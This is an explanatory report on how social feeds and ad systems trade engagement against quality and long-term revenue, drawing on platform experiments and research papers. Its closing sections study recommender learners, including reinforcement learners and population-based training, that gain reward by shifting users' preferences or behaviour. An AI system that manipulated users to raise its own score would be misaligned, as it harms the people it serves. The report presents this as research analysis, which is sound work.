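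### The evidence on engagement and quality

Companies have the best data on this and publish little of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Many participants had found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement, which they described as large and a serious problem for ranking. They hadn't found them everywhere, and the correlations were stronger for posts about politics and health and for posts reshared through long chains.

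The same review collects leaked Facebook documents, including a 2019 internal analysis which found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. Another internal analysis, from 2020, found that among the 1% or 2% of posts with the widest reach, surveyed users judged more posts than usual to be "bad for the world" and fewer to be "good for the world". The second result is about users' opinions of what benefits society, so it has no direct bearing on revenue.

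A third finding resembles the headline model. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. Their main method was to copy posts that already had high engagement. They could use the engagement figures to choose what to post without knowing anything about their audience. Facebook has changed its ranking many times since these findings.

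These correlations can also mislead, because analysts often have data only on posts that a feed has already shown. A feed that uses both engagement and quality will show a poor post only if its predicted engagement is very high, and a dull post only if its quality is very high. Among the posts shown, engagement and quality will then be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in the full set. For example, if the two are independent and the feed shows the top tenth of posts by e + q, their correlation among the posts shown is about −0.71. It isn't clear whether Facebook's 2019 analysis covered all the available posts or only those that users had seen. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this selection effect, but the workshop's participants still thought there was often enough evidence to infer a real negative relationship.

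The same complication affects comparisons between ranked and chronological feeds. When researchers gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal feeds both ranked posts by engagement and demoted poor ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether ranking by engagement alone improves quality.

In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected every post with a link to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, over 10 million in all. They rated the sites with scores pooled from fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared posts by the same user so that differences in followers couldn't explain the result. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-rated sites got more likes and reshares than their links to higher-rated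 ones. This held even on Mastodon, which has no engagement ranking, so what people like to share is probably part of the cause.

The effect was small, however. Links to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than the same person's links to the best ones, and the correlation between quality and engagement was around −0.01, much weaker than the −0.2 in the worked example. High-quality news also got far more engagement in total, because people posted much more of it.

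Researchers find larger gaps when they compare outlets instead. According to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post on Facebook, against 915 for high-quality ones. But outlets differ in their audiences, their subjects and how often they post (the high-quality ones posted about twice as much), and any of these could explain part of the gap. The 7% figure is a better estimate of the effect of quality itself, at least for news.

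Quality is also different from tone. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) reports that negative news got less engagement than other news across six countries. A feed that ranks by engagement therefore won't necessarily be gloomy.

An average can also hide large differences between users. In *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, Moehring (2023) studied Reddit's politics forum, where people share and discuss news articles. He used an open-source copy of Reddit's code to find the scores that ordered the posts. Two posts with almost equal scores are much alike, but one has to go above the other, so he could measure the effect of position alone. Moving a post from second place to first raised the number of comments it received by 43.6%. He combined this result with a model of which users comment on which posts to simulate a feed that maximised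 each person's comments.

Under that feed, people who usually engaged with credible publishers kept doing so, while those who usually engaged with less credible publishers got even more of them. In terms of Cunningham's model, γ varies from person to person, and a personalised feed identifies the people for whom γ is most negative.

Moehring also estimated how much engagement a feed would lose by correcting this. A feed optimised only for credibility would lose 5.0%. A compromise that raised the average user's share of engagement with highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points would lose only 2.0%. As in the table above, the first gains in quality require only a small sacrifice. These estimates come from simulations that measure engagement by comments, so we can't tell from them whether revenue would rise or fall. Moehring's main argument for why a company should care is that advertisers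 don't like to appear next to dubious news.

Reshares may be more strongly linked to poor quality than clicks are because of who reshares. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models people who are trying to learn a fact, such as how well a vaccine works, from ranked news items. Everyone clicks, but people mainly like or share items close to what they already believe, and those with extreme beliefs do so most. Giving likes and shares more weight therefore raises engagement and pushes extreme items up the ranking, so the news people read becomes less accurate even if no publisher lies. The paper assumes that the company profits from engagement, so its result concerns harm to the public and can't show that the company loses anything.

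### Clicks on ads and sales

When an ad draws bad clicks, the advertiser has reason to complain. A bootmaker who pays $2 a click is paying for the wrong thing if the people who click don't buy boots.

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising* (2012), Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues tested whether clicks are a good proxy for purchases. They ran experiments within 58 campaigns of display ads (banners on web pages) for products ranging from shoes to credit cards. In each campaign, they showed the ad to randomly chosen web users and recorded who clicked, who later visited the brand's website and who bought something within seven days. They then trained a separate model to predict each outcome and tested how well each model predicted purchases.

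Each model's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. The models trained on clicks averaged 0.49, no better at finding buyers than random guessing, which scores 0.5. Another measure compares the number of purchases made by the fifth of users whom a model ranks highest with the number a random fifth would make.

| Outcome used for training | Purchases in the top fifth, compared with chance |
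|---|---|
| Clicks on the ad | 9% fewer |
| Purchases | 21% more |
| Visits to the brand's website | 61% more |

Website visits predicted purchases better than past purchases did. In about half the campaigns, fewer than one ad showing in a million led to a purchase, so a model trained on purchases had very little to learn from. Visits are much more common, and the people who make them resemble buyers. Clicks were also plentiful, but the people who clicked did not resemble buyers. A proxy can therefore be better training data than the real goal if it is plentiful and close enough to that goal.

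Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that the industry itself caused this, because designers whose ads had been judged by clicks for years had learned to make flashy ones that promised prizes, sometimes weakening the brand's message. Publishers responded to clicks in the same way. The result may therefore be less true of ads designed for purposes other than getting clicks, and banners from 2011 aren't much like the ads in a modern feed. All four researchers also had ties to m6d, a company that sold ad targeting, though they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

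Clicks can also mislead online shops about which recommendations raise sales. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed published field tests and concluded that click-through rate is usually not a true measure of business value, except where someone pays by the click. At eBay, a new ranking method raised clicks by only about 3% but revenue by 6%. In a shop for mobile games, neither views nor downloads reliably predicted sales, partly because some recommendation methods steered people towards free trials. At an online DVD seller, recommendations based on what similar customers had bought raised sales by 35% compared with having no recommendations, but those based on what similar customers had only looked at had no statistically significant effect.

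Clicks can also move from one part of a site to another without raising the total. Better recommendations on Google News drew about 30% more clicks among fairly active users, but Jannach and Jugovac note that these came at the expense of other parts of the page, and the site as a whole got no more clicks than before. Counting only the clicks on recommendations would have overstated the benefit.

Clicks and sales still diverged, though less dramatically, with Meta's improved ad models of 2026, which raised conversions by nearly twice as much as clicks. It is unsurprising that both rose, because Meta designs its models with conversions in mind.

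A platform can profit for a while from clicks that rarely lead to sales. Suppose the bootmaker earns $40 on each pair before paying for ads, and the platform can show his ad to either of two groups. Hikers click 1% of the time, and 6% of those who click buy boots. Bored teenagers click 3% of the time, and 1% of those who click buy. The figures below are for 1,000 showings.

| | Hikers | Bored teenagers |
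|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 30 |
| Platform's revenue at $2 a click | $20 | $60 |
| Average number of sales | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bootmaker's earnings before paying for ads | $24 | $12 |
| Bootmaker's profit or loss | +$4 | −$48 |
| Platform's revenue at $30 a sale | $18 | $9 |

At $2 a click, the platform earns three times as much from the teenagers as from the hikers. But the bootmaker loses $48 every thousand times the teenagers are shown his ad, and when he notices, he will cut his bid or leave. He can pay at most 40 cents for a teenager's click without losing money, and at that price the platform earns $12, less than it would have earned from the hikers. The extra revenue from bad clicks lasts only until advertisers work out what the clicks are worth.

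If he pays $30 for each sale instead, the platform earns more by showing the ad to hikers, which is what he wants. Paying for conversions is appealing because the advertiser no longer has to guess how many clicks make a sale, and whoever chooses the audience loses money by choosing badly. Dalessandro and colleagues describe contracts in which a targeting firm buys the ad space itself and gets paid only for the purchases that follow, so it has no reason to seek clicks that don't lead to sales.

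But a purchase that follows an ad isn't necessarily a purchase that the ad caused. What the bootmaker should want to know is the difference

P(buy | shown the ad) − P(buy | not shown the ad)

and clicks are useless for estimating the second term, because nobody can click on an ad that they haven't seen. Sales can be used to estimate it, but only if the advertiser keeps track of some people who didn't see the ad. Payment by the sale doesn't require this, so a targeting firm can make good money by finding people who were about to buy boots anyway.

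Advertisers often make matters worse with last-click attribution, a rule that credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked. *From Clicks to Conversions* (Chagniot, Vasile and Rohde, 2020), by three researchers affiliated with the advertising company Criteo, points out that this rewards clicks that accompany sales without causing them. For example, a man who has already chosen his boots may search for the shop by name and click its ad because it is first on the page. The ad then gets credit for the sale.

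## Gains in a short test that become losses in revenue

A team that judges changes by revenue instead of clicks can still launch one that loses money, because most teams stop measuring after a few weeks. Suppose a feed starts to show an ad after every five posts instead of every six. Revenue rises the same afternoon, but almost all of the losses come after a two-week test would have ended. Over the following months, people may learn to scroll past ads without looking, open the app less often or stop using it, and advertisers who get fewer sales for their money will lower their bids.

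Researchers use the term user learning for lasting changes in behaviour caused by people's earlier experience of a service. One example is ad blindness, where people learn to overlook ads. The opposite is ad sightedness, where people become more willing to look at ads because recent ones were good. Notifications probably work similarly. Someone who gets ten pointless alerts a day may open several this week and switch them all off next month.

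In an invented example, extra ads raise revenue by 6% at once, but people's willingness to click on ads eventually falls by 8%. If advertisers pay by the click, then

revenue on day t ÷ revenue without the change = 1.06 × [1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−t/60))]

The 60 is a time constant in days, so about 63% of the eventual fall has happened after 60 days and about 86% after 120.

| Day | Change in revenue on that day | Average change since the start |
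|---|---|---|
| 14 | +4.2% | +5.1% |
| 60 | +0.6% | +2.9% |
| 90 | −0.6% | +1.9% |
| 180 | −2.1% | +0.2% |
| 365 | −2.5% | −1.1% |

A 14-day test would show an average gain of 5.1%, with a gain of about 4.2% on the last day. The lasting effect is a loss of about 2.5%, since 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975. Daily revenue drops below its old level around day 74, but total revenue stays ahead until about day 198, so a manager with a half-year target has good reason to launch the change. A test lasting a full quarter would still show an average gain of 1.9%, although the change would be losing money by the end.

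### Google's study of search ads

The best-known measurements of user learning come from Google's search ads, not from a social feed. People who search want something in particular, often something to buy, so an ad can help them in a way that an ad in a social feed rarely does. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured how the ads people have already seen affect their willingness to click on later ones.

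*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, the three researchers' summary of their work, explains why they couldn't measure the effect of learning simply by running an A/B test for several months and watching how the difference between the groups changed. The immediate effect of an extra ad is usually much larger than the effect of learning, and it drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, so even a small drift can hide the learning. If an extra ad earns more in December than in October, for example, revenue in the test group may hold up while people are steadily losing interest in ads. The team found it basically impossible to correct for the drift with statistical models, so it changed the design of the experiment.

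Its first solution was a post-period. The experiment has three stages:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the normal ads, and the researchers check that the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which can last several months, one group sees the changed ads and the other continues as before.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the normal ads again.

During the post-period, both groups see the same screen, so any difference in clicking must come from what people learned earlier. In the invented example, people who had seen extra ads for 60 days would still click on about 5% fewer of the normal ads than the other group. The drawback is that the researchers learn nothing until the treatment ends.

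Their second solution gives a reading every day. Alongside the group that always sees the extra ads, they run another experiment with the same extra ads but draw its members afresh each day from a large pool. Somebody drawn on Tuesday sees the extra ads on Tuesday and almost certainly goes back to normal ads on Wednesday. On any given day, both groups see the same extra ads, but only the fixed group has had months to get used to them. The effect of learning up to day t is therefore

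learning(t) = (clicks per ad in the fixed group ÷ clicks per ad in the fresh group) − 1

If the fresh group clicks on 2% of its ads on day 60 and the fixed group on 1.9%, learning has reached −5%. Comparing the fixed group with people who see normal ads wouldn't isolate this effect, because the extra ads may be less relevant and get fewer clicks even from people seeing them for the first time. Google identified people by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser, so the researchers called the comparison between the fresh and fixed groups the cookie-cookie-day method.

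They used it to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In some groups people became less willing to click and in others more, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. The learning followed roughly the same kind of curve each time:

learning(t) ≈ L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here L is the final effect, which differed from one change to another, and τ is the time constant, which was about the same for all ten. Because τ was so similar, analysts could estimate the final effect from an early reading. With a τ of 60 days, about 21% of the final effect has appeared by day 14, so they could multiply the day-14 reading by 4.8, though this would multiply any error in the reading by the same amount.

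Even with daily readings, a study typically took about three months, which is too long to wait before each launch. The team therefore built a model that predicts L from things it can measure immediately. Hohnhold and colleagues found that the main causes of blindness and sightedness were the relevance of the ads people had seen and the quality of the pages those ads led to. Google could then use a long-term criterion for launching changes that combined the immediate effect with the predicted learning. If the company in the invented example had used such a criterion, it would have multiplied 1.06 by 0.92 and rejected the extra ads after a fortnight.

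The criterion is only as good as the model, and each long study gave the researchers just one data point. Several studies also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, so the researchers kept their models simple. They found changes to page layout much harder to predict than changes to the number or ranking of ads.

The apparent learning could also have been an artefact of who stayed in the fixed group, since people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues have a good answer to this. They ran comparisons where there should have been no effect, found that stronger treatments had stronger effects, and argue that such an artefact would be unlikely to vary with the quality of the ads. But the design can't measure how advertisers react, because advertisers deal with both groups at once.

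In response to these results, Google changed its search ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. The change gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. On phones, where the learning was strong, Google cut the number of search ads by about 50% over two years. The researchers describe the effects on users and the business as positive but don't give revenue figures.

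The cut on phones also illustrates the opposite mistake of rejecting a profitable change because it loses money at first. Suppose that removing some ads immediately cuts revenue by 5%, and that people gradually become 8% more willing to click on the rest, with the same time constant of 60 days. On day 14 revenue is down 3.4%, and the team will probably abandon the idea. If the team had kept the change, revenue would have ended up 2.6% higher.

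### Bing's faulty ranker

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave people very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again when their first attempt failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now better than the results around them. Microsoft's executives judged Bing largely by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a team that followed those measures literally would have kept the bug.

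This is a more extreme case than extra ads, since the product was plainly broken. Kohavi and colleagues compare the gain to what a shop gets by raising its prices, when revenue goes up for a while and then customers go elsewhere. They didn't leave the bug in place to measure Bing's eventual loss of revenue, so the long-run loss is their expectation. It is a reasonable one, because users can easily switch to another search engine.

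To find a better criterion, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after half an hour without activity. Queries per session should generally fall as the search engine improves, because people find what they want in fewer tries. Users per month can't be the criterion in an A/B test, since the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if people are satisfied and come back. It became a key part of Bing's criterion, and it is close to what this report calls retention.

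Bing still wanted revenue, so it looked for changes that raised revenue per user without harming measures of user engagement. The two goals could conflict even when a change added useful information to an ad. Bing (2013) describes a test that added links to ads to take people straight to the relevant part of an advertiser's site. The links increased revenue by tens of millions of dollars but made the engagement measures worse.

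Recorded clicks can also rise when people aren't clicking more. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever somebody clicked on a search result, which slowed the page slightly, yet the number of recorded clicks rose. Several browsers drop the message that records a click if the user leaves the page too quickly, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive. Kohavi and colleagues cite research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft which found that delays of a few hundred milliseconds seriously damage revenue. A team could therefore lose money by slowing its site down, even as its recorded clicks went up.

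A bad experience can affect people long after it ends. When a different bug gave some Bing users very poor service, their behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal three months after the company fixed it. After a less drastic 47-day experiment, the effects on sessions per user seemed to last about three weeks.

The same paper contains evidence against the idea that early results often reverse. Kohavi and colleagues looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect became significant in the opposite direction as people got used to a new feature, and they found none. Effects that were significant at the start more often grew in the same direction. They also warn that most apparent trends in the first few days are noise. If a change has no effect, the result after the first day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would count as normal after three weeks.

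Their search is good evidence that most short tests correctly show whether a change raises or lowers the measure they track, but it is weaker evidence about revenue over a year. Few tests last long enough for a slow reversal to appear. Bing also chose to measure sessions per user, which is less likely to reverse than revenue because a bad change doesn't usually make people come back more often at first.

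### Pandora's 21-month experiment

An experiment has to run for more than a year to detect a reversal that takes a year. Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran one from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which almost 35 million listeners stayed in the same group throughout. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each break. Another 10% of listeners had the normal schedule of four breaks an hour and an average of 1.5 ads in each.

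The groups' ad loads differed less than planned, because Pandora couldn't always find a suitable ad and because the experiment applied only to its mobile app. The group with the fewest ads heard 2.7 an hour and the group with the most heard 5.0, compared with 3.6 on the normal schedule. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1%. Listeners slightly preferred many short ad breaks to a few long ones, but the difference was small.

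The effect grew for 12 to 15 months. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in listening when the number of ads goes up by 1%, was about −0.02 after one month and −0.07 by the end of the experiment. A one-month test would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of the effect. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that in a second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users over 18 months, the effect on listening also took more than a year to settle.

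People mainly reacted by coming back less often. Only about 18% of the fall in listening came from shorter listening on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from fewer days of use, and 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. This helps explain the delay, since someone halfway through a drive to work will sit through an ad but may choose a different app the next morning.

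The group with the highest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than people on the normal schedule and listened for about 3% fewer hours, so they still heard roughly 34% more ads in total (1.38 × 0.97). A short test would have underestimated the drop in listening by a factor of three, but it would still have correctly shown that more ads meant more opportunities to earn money. Heavier ad loads also led some listeners to pay $4.99 a month for the version without ads.

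It is harder to say whether Pandora earned more overall. It could have run out of advertisers willing to pay for the extra ads, and advertisers might have paid less if listeners began to ignore the ads. Goli and colleagues agreed with Pandora's management not to discuss what the company should have done.

Pandora could not have accurately measured how extra ads affect listening from its ordinary records, without an experiment. Several standard statistical methods, applied only to people on the normal ad schedule, gave estimates of the fall in listening that ranged from 3.5% to 11.5% for each extra ad per hour. The true figure was about 2.1%. One cause of the error was a limit on how often anyone could hear the same ad. People who listened all day ran out of ads, which made it look as though fewer ads had caused them to listen for longer.

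### Ads in social feeds

LinkedIn's experiments on the gap between ads are more relevant because they took place in a feed. Yan and colleagues measured learning by adapting Google's method. They compared the fixed group for each gap with a pool of about 50 million people who had a 0.42% chance of getting the same gap. LinkedIn members log in, so the researchers could follow accounts instead of cookies.

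With a gap of 3 between ads instead of the usual 6, people gradually became less willing to click on ads, and with a gap of 9 they became more willing. Most of these effects were still growing after three months, but they were still far too small to cancel the immediate gain in revenue from extra ads.

People who visited more often learned faster. Daily users reacted strongly at the start and then changed little, while people who had been away for a month took much longer to reach a similar level of ad blindness. A two-week test therefore works much better for heavy users than for occasional ones.

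An engagement total can hide this difference. At LinkedIn, the number of interactions with ordinary posts showed no measurable change after the initial drop, even though the number of people who interacted at all changed over time. Daily and weekly users supply most of the interactions, so the total barely changes when occasional users gradually leave.

Facebook has run a much longer test. Since 2013 it has shown almost no ads to a randomly chosen group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, from the day they open their accounts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from this group. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month, and made some of the offers real so that people had a reason to answer honestly.

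The typical person without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the typical person with ads wanted $31.04. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the survey was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. However, people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers suggest that the ads may have taken people elsewhere, since clicking on an ad takes them out of the app.

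Ads bring in nearly all of the company's revenue, so 9.4% less time is a small loss by comparison. The result is less useful for deciding whether Facebook should show a few more ads or a few fewer, because no group had an intermediate load. The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook within the previous month, so it left out anyone the ads had already driven away. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research.

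In search, ads may make people happier with the service. Sahni and Zhang (2024) studied an experiment in which a search engine showed some users 17% fewer ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the people who saw more ads were more satisfied, and Goli and colleagues add that more prominent ads increased use of the search engine. Sahni and Zhang's explanation is that ads can supply information missing from the ordinary results.

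This result and Google's can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Google found that the effect of ads depends on their quality, so showing more ads could make people more willing to look at them if the ads are good, and less willing if they are poor. Google's cut also applied to phones, where ads take up more of the screen.

The most recent experiment tests the quantity and quality of ads separately. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension on their computers. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. It then hid ads from one group. For a second group, it kept the number of ads the same but replaced many of them with ads Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

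Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6% over the next six weeks, and the effect didn't grow during about 13 more weeks of hiding ads. People reacted much more to ads meant for somebody else. They clicked on fewer of them and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook, though this figure may be imprecise because the comparison included fewer than a thousand people.

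These results have several limitations. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual ads on their phones. The researchers had recruited them through Facebook ads, which probably favoured people who don't mind ads. And 19 weeks is much shorter than the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to react fully.

Despite those reservations, three very different experiments produced very similar estimates of how much less time people spend on a service when they see more ads. The last column below is based on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the change in ads.

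| Experiment | Difference in ads | Duration | Effect on time | Implied effect of 10% more ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and colleagues, Pandora | 84% more per hour (highest group against lowest) | 21 months | About 4.5% less | About 0.7% less |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Facebook | Normal load against almost none | Up to 9 years | 9.4% less | About 0.9% less |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Facebook | 82% fewer | 6 weeks | 6% more | About 0.7% less |

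Showing 10% more ads lowers revenue through lost time alone only if the time people spend on the feed falls by more than 9%, because 1.10 × 0.91 is about 1. The measured effects are less than about a tenth of that. A feed company that adds ads will therefore lose revenue only if people also become much less willing to click on them, advertisers pay much less for them, or the extra ads were worth very little to begin with.

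### When the delay reverses a decision

A gain turns into a loss if the eventual loss is large enough to cancel the immediate gain. If the gain is g and the later loss is L, both as fractions, revenue ends up lower when

(1 + g) × (1 − L) < 1, or equivalently L > g / (1 + g)

An immediate gain of 6% becomes a net loss if the later loss exceeds about 5.7%. In most of the experiments on the number of ads, the immediate gain was large and the delayed loss small, so a two-week test would exaggerate the benefit but still lead to the right decision. The risk of a wrong decision increases as a company adds more ads. The best ads are already in the feed, so each additional one brings in less immediate revenue, but it may annoy people just as much.

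Changes to ordinary posts are different because they bring in little revenue at first. Suppose a new ranking shows more posts like the one about the actor with the blurred face. Clicks rise by 2%, revenue initially stays the same, and over several months people use the app on 0.3% fewer days. Here g is zero, so any later loss of revenue makes the change a net loss. If revenue fell in proportion to use, Meta would lose about $194 million a quarter at its present size. Yet the team would see a clear success, since a test can easily detect a 2% rise in clicks.

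The loss would be almost impossible to detect in a short test. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of days people use the app equals the mean, and the time constant is again 60 days. By the rule of thumb for the size of an A/B test, each group needs about 1.8 million people to detect the full 0.3% fall. But the fall averages only about 0.03% over the first two weeks, so each group would need about 150 million people to detect it in that time.

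Running a test for longer helps mainly because the effect gets bigger. Kohavi and colleagues found that it doesn't make the measurement of sessions per user more precise, because the differences between people who visit often and people who rarely visit keep growing, which cancels the benefit of the extra data. To get more precision, a team has to put more people in the test.

How long a test needs to run depends on the time constant. If the test is much shorter than the time constant, the share of the final effect it measures, on average, is roughly the test's length divided by twice the time constant. Two weeks is probably enough to learn how daily users react to a new ad layout. It isn't enough for occasional users, who may open the app only once in that time, or for a decline in quality that people notice gradually. Even a three-month holdout would have ended while Pandora's listeners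 were still reacting. Some losses, such as legal costs, can't be measured by comparing two groups of users, because they affect the whole company and may take years to arrive.

A company can't solve the problem by testing everything for a year. It would have to keep millions of people on versions of the feed it suspects are worse, and by the time the results came in, the rest of the product would have changed. Google ran a few long studies and used them to predict the long-term effects of other changes, and statisticians have since developed other ways to make such predictions. The predictions are least reliable for the kinds of change a company has never studied for long.

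## Whether feeds change their users to make them click

Google's studies of search ads found that people became more or less willing to click depending on the ads they had already seen. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell claims that social media feeds cause a much bigger change, altering people's political views because people with altered views click more. If he is right, a feed can raise its clicks without getting better at finding posts that people like.

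His argument has five steps:

1. Designers build the feed to maximise clicks.
2. A more predictable person clicks more, because the feed can pick posts that she is likely to click on.
3. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. The software therefore learns to move people towards the extremes.
5. The extra clicks bring in more revenue.

Russell includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he made the same case in his BBC Reith Lectures and said that feeds had been more successful than any dictator at changing what people take in.

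The argument starts from the claim that feeds maximise clicks, which is nearly right. Large feeds now maximise a weighted score of many reactions, but the argument works equally well for likes or viewing time. Its other steps are more doubtful.

### Whether predictable people click more

Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives the feed no clicks. Predictability helps a feed get clicks only if there is some kind of post that the person clicks on very often and the feed has plenty of it.

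Russell is one of the four researchers behind a simulation that builds in this condition. In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, each simulated user picks one item from those on offer. If all items are equally common, the probability of picking item x is proportional to

e^(β × value of x to the user)

The number β sets how consistently she picks what she values most. Suppose one item is worth 1 to her and another is worth 0. With a β of 1 she picks the better one 73% of the time, and with a β of 4 she picks it 98% of the time. The same two items therefore produce about a third more engagement from the more predictable user. The simulated user always picks one of the items, although a real person could ignore both.

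People with extreme views may be more predictable, at least about politics. A committed partisan may click on every story about the other side's corruption. But most people's feeds also cover other subjects, and the same partisan may be as unpredictable as anyone else about cookery and football. Hostile political posts may also get a lot of clicks even if the people who click on them aren't unusually predictable.

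Even if feeds gain from making people predictable, they could do so without politics. A man who watches every clip of his football team is about as predictable as a user can be. Russell would need to show that extremism is an easier or more rewarding way to make people predictable than football.

### Objectives that look ahead

Whether software learns to change people depends on how engineers train it. Some models are trained to predict a user's next click. If a post changes what she will click on next month, training doesn't reward the model for those later clicks, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to change her. Researchers call such an objective myopic, or short-sighted.

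A reinforcement learner can have such an incentive. This kind of software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions lead to the most reward over time. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, designed one for feeds and tested it on synthetic data and records from online shopping. It estimates the value of recommending item i to a user with history s as

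Q(s, i) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward from this recommendation, r₁ is the reward from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the objective is short-sighted again. Zou and colleagues calculate each reward as a weighted sum of clicks, how far the user scrolls and how soon she returns.

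Suppose a woman will see one of two posts and then twenty more. She has a 5% chance of clicking on post A, which leaves her chance of clicking on each later post at 5%. She has a 2% chance of clicking on post B, which raises her chance of clicking on each later post to 6%. A feed that maximises only the next click shows her A. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, A is worth about 0.66 discounted clicks and B about 0.75, so a feed that also counts later clicks shows her B. The choice switches from A to B when γ rises above about 0.75.

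Post B could be a video that makes her more partisan or the first episode of a cookery series she will go on to enjoy. The formula gives both the same value. The cookery series shows her something she didn't know was available, whereas Russell claims that feeds change what people want, which is presumably harder to do.

Even with a long-horizon objective, the software has to estimate which posts change people. Suppose one kind of political video raises a person's clicks over the following month by 0.1%, and the standard deviation of monthly clicks is twice the mean. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting that effect would take about 64 million people who had seen the video and 64 million who hadn't. Large feeds have that many users, but they would need similar amounts of data on other kinds of post and separate estimates for different kinds of user. Learning how to change anyone's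 politics would therefore be about as hard for a feed as tracing revenue to one post is for a company. Showing people what they already like is a much easier way to get more clicks.

A short-sighted feed can still change people by accident. If a man clicks on a video about immigration, the feed shows him more, and his interest may grow. Engineers then retrain the model on his new clicks, and it recommends still more. His views may end up far from where they started, although the training never rewarded the model for changing them.

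### How selection can bring the incentive back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that using only short-sighted models does not always avoid the problem. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training. A change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, and the learner may then start to act on it.

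They tested this with a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating takes half a point off its score in the current round but adds a full point in the next. Training rewarded only the current round's score, so the learners should always have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

The researchers then trained many learners at once with a method called population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. A learner that happened to cooperate in one round started the next with an extra point, so it scored well and the method copied it. Selection between learners thus rewarded effects on later rounds, even though each learner's own training was still entirely short-sighted.

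Selection wasn't the only cause. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, set to count only the current round's reward, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm can credit the current move with a reward that the previous move earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed. Whenever the feed shows a user an article at the top, users of that type become more interested in its topic. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and those who don't become less likely to. The learner that runs the feed is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared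 only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. In less accurate learners, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

Recommendations change users in this toy feed because the researchers wrote that into its rules, so the feed can't show how easily real people change. It does show that two training methods with the same score can affect users differently.

Companies also select between models when they use A/B tests to decide what to launch. If each person stays on one version of the feed throughout a test, a version that makes its users easier to please will get credit for the clicks that follow. Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests, and these tests usually last a few weeks, which gives a feed little time to change anyone's politics. But a company that makes hundreds of launch decisions this way could favour versions that change their users without anyone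 intending it.

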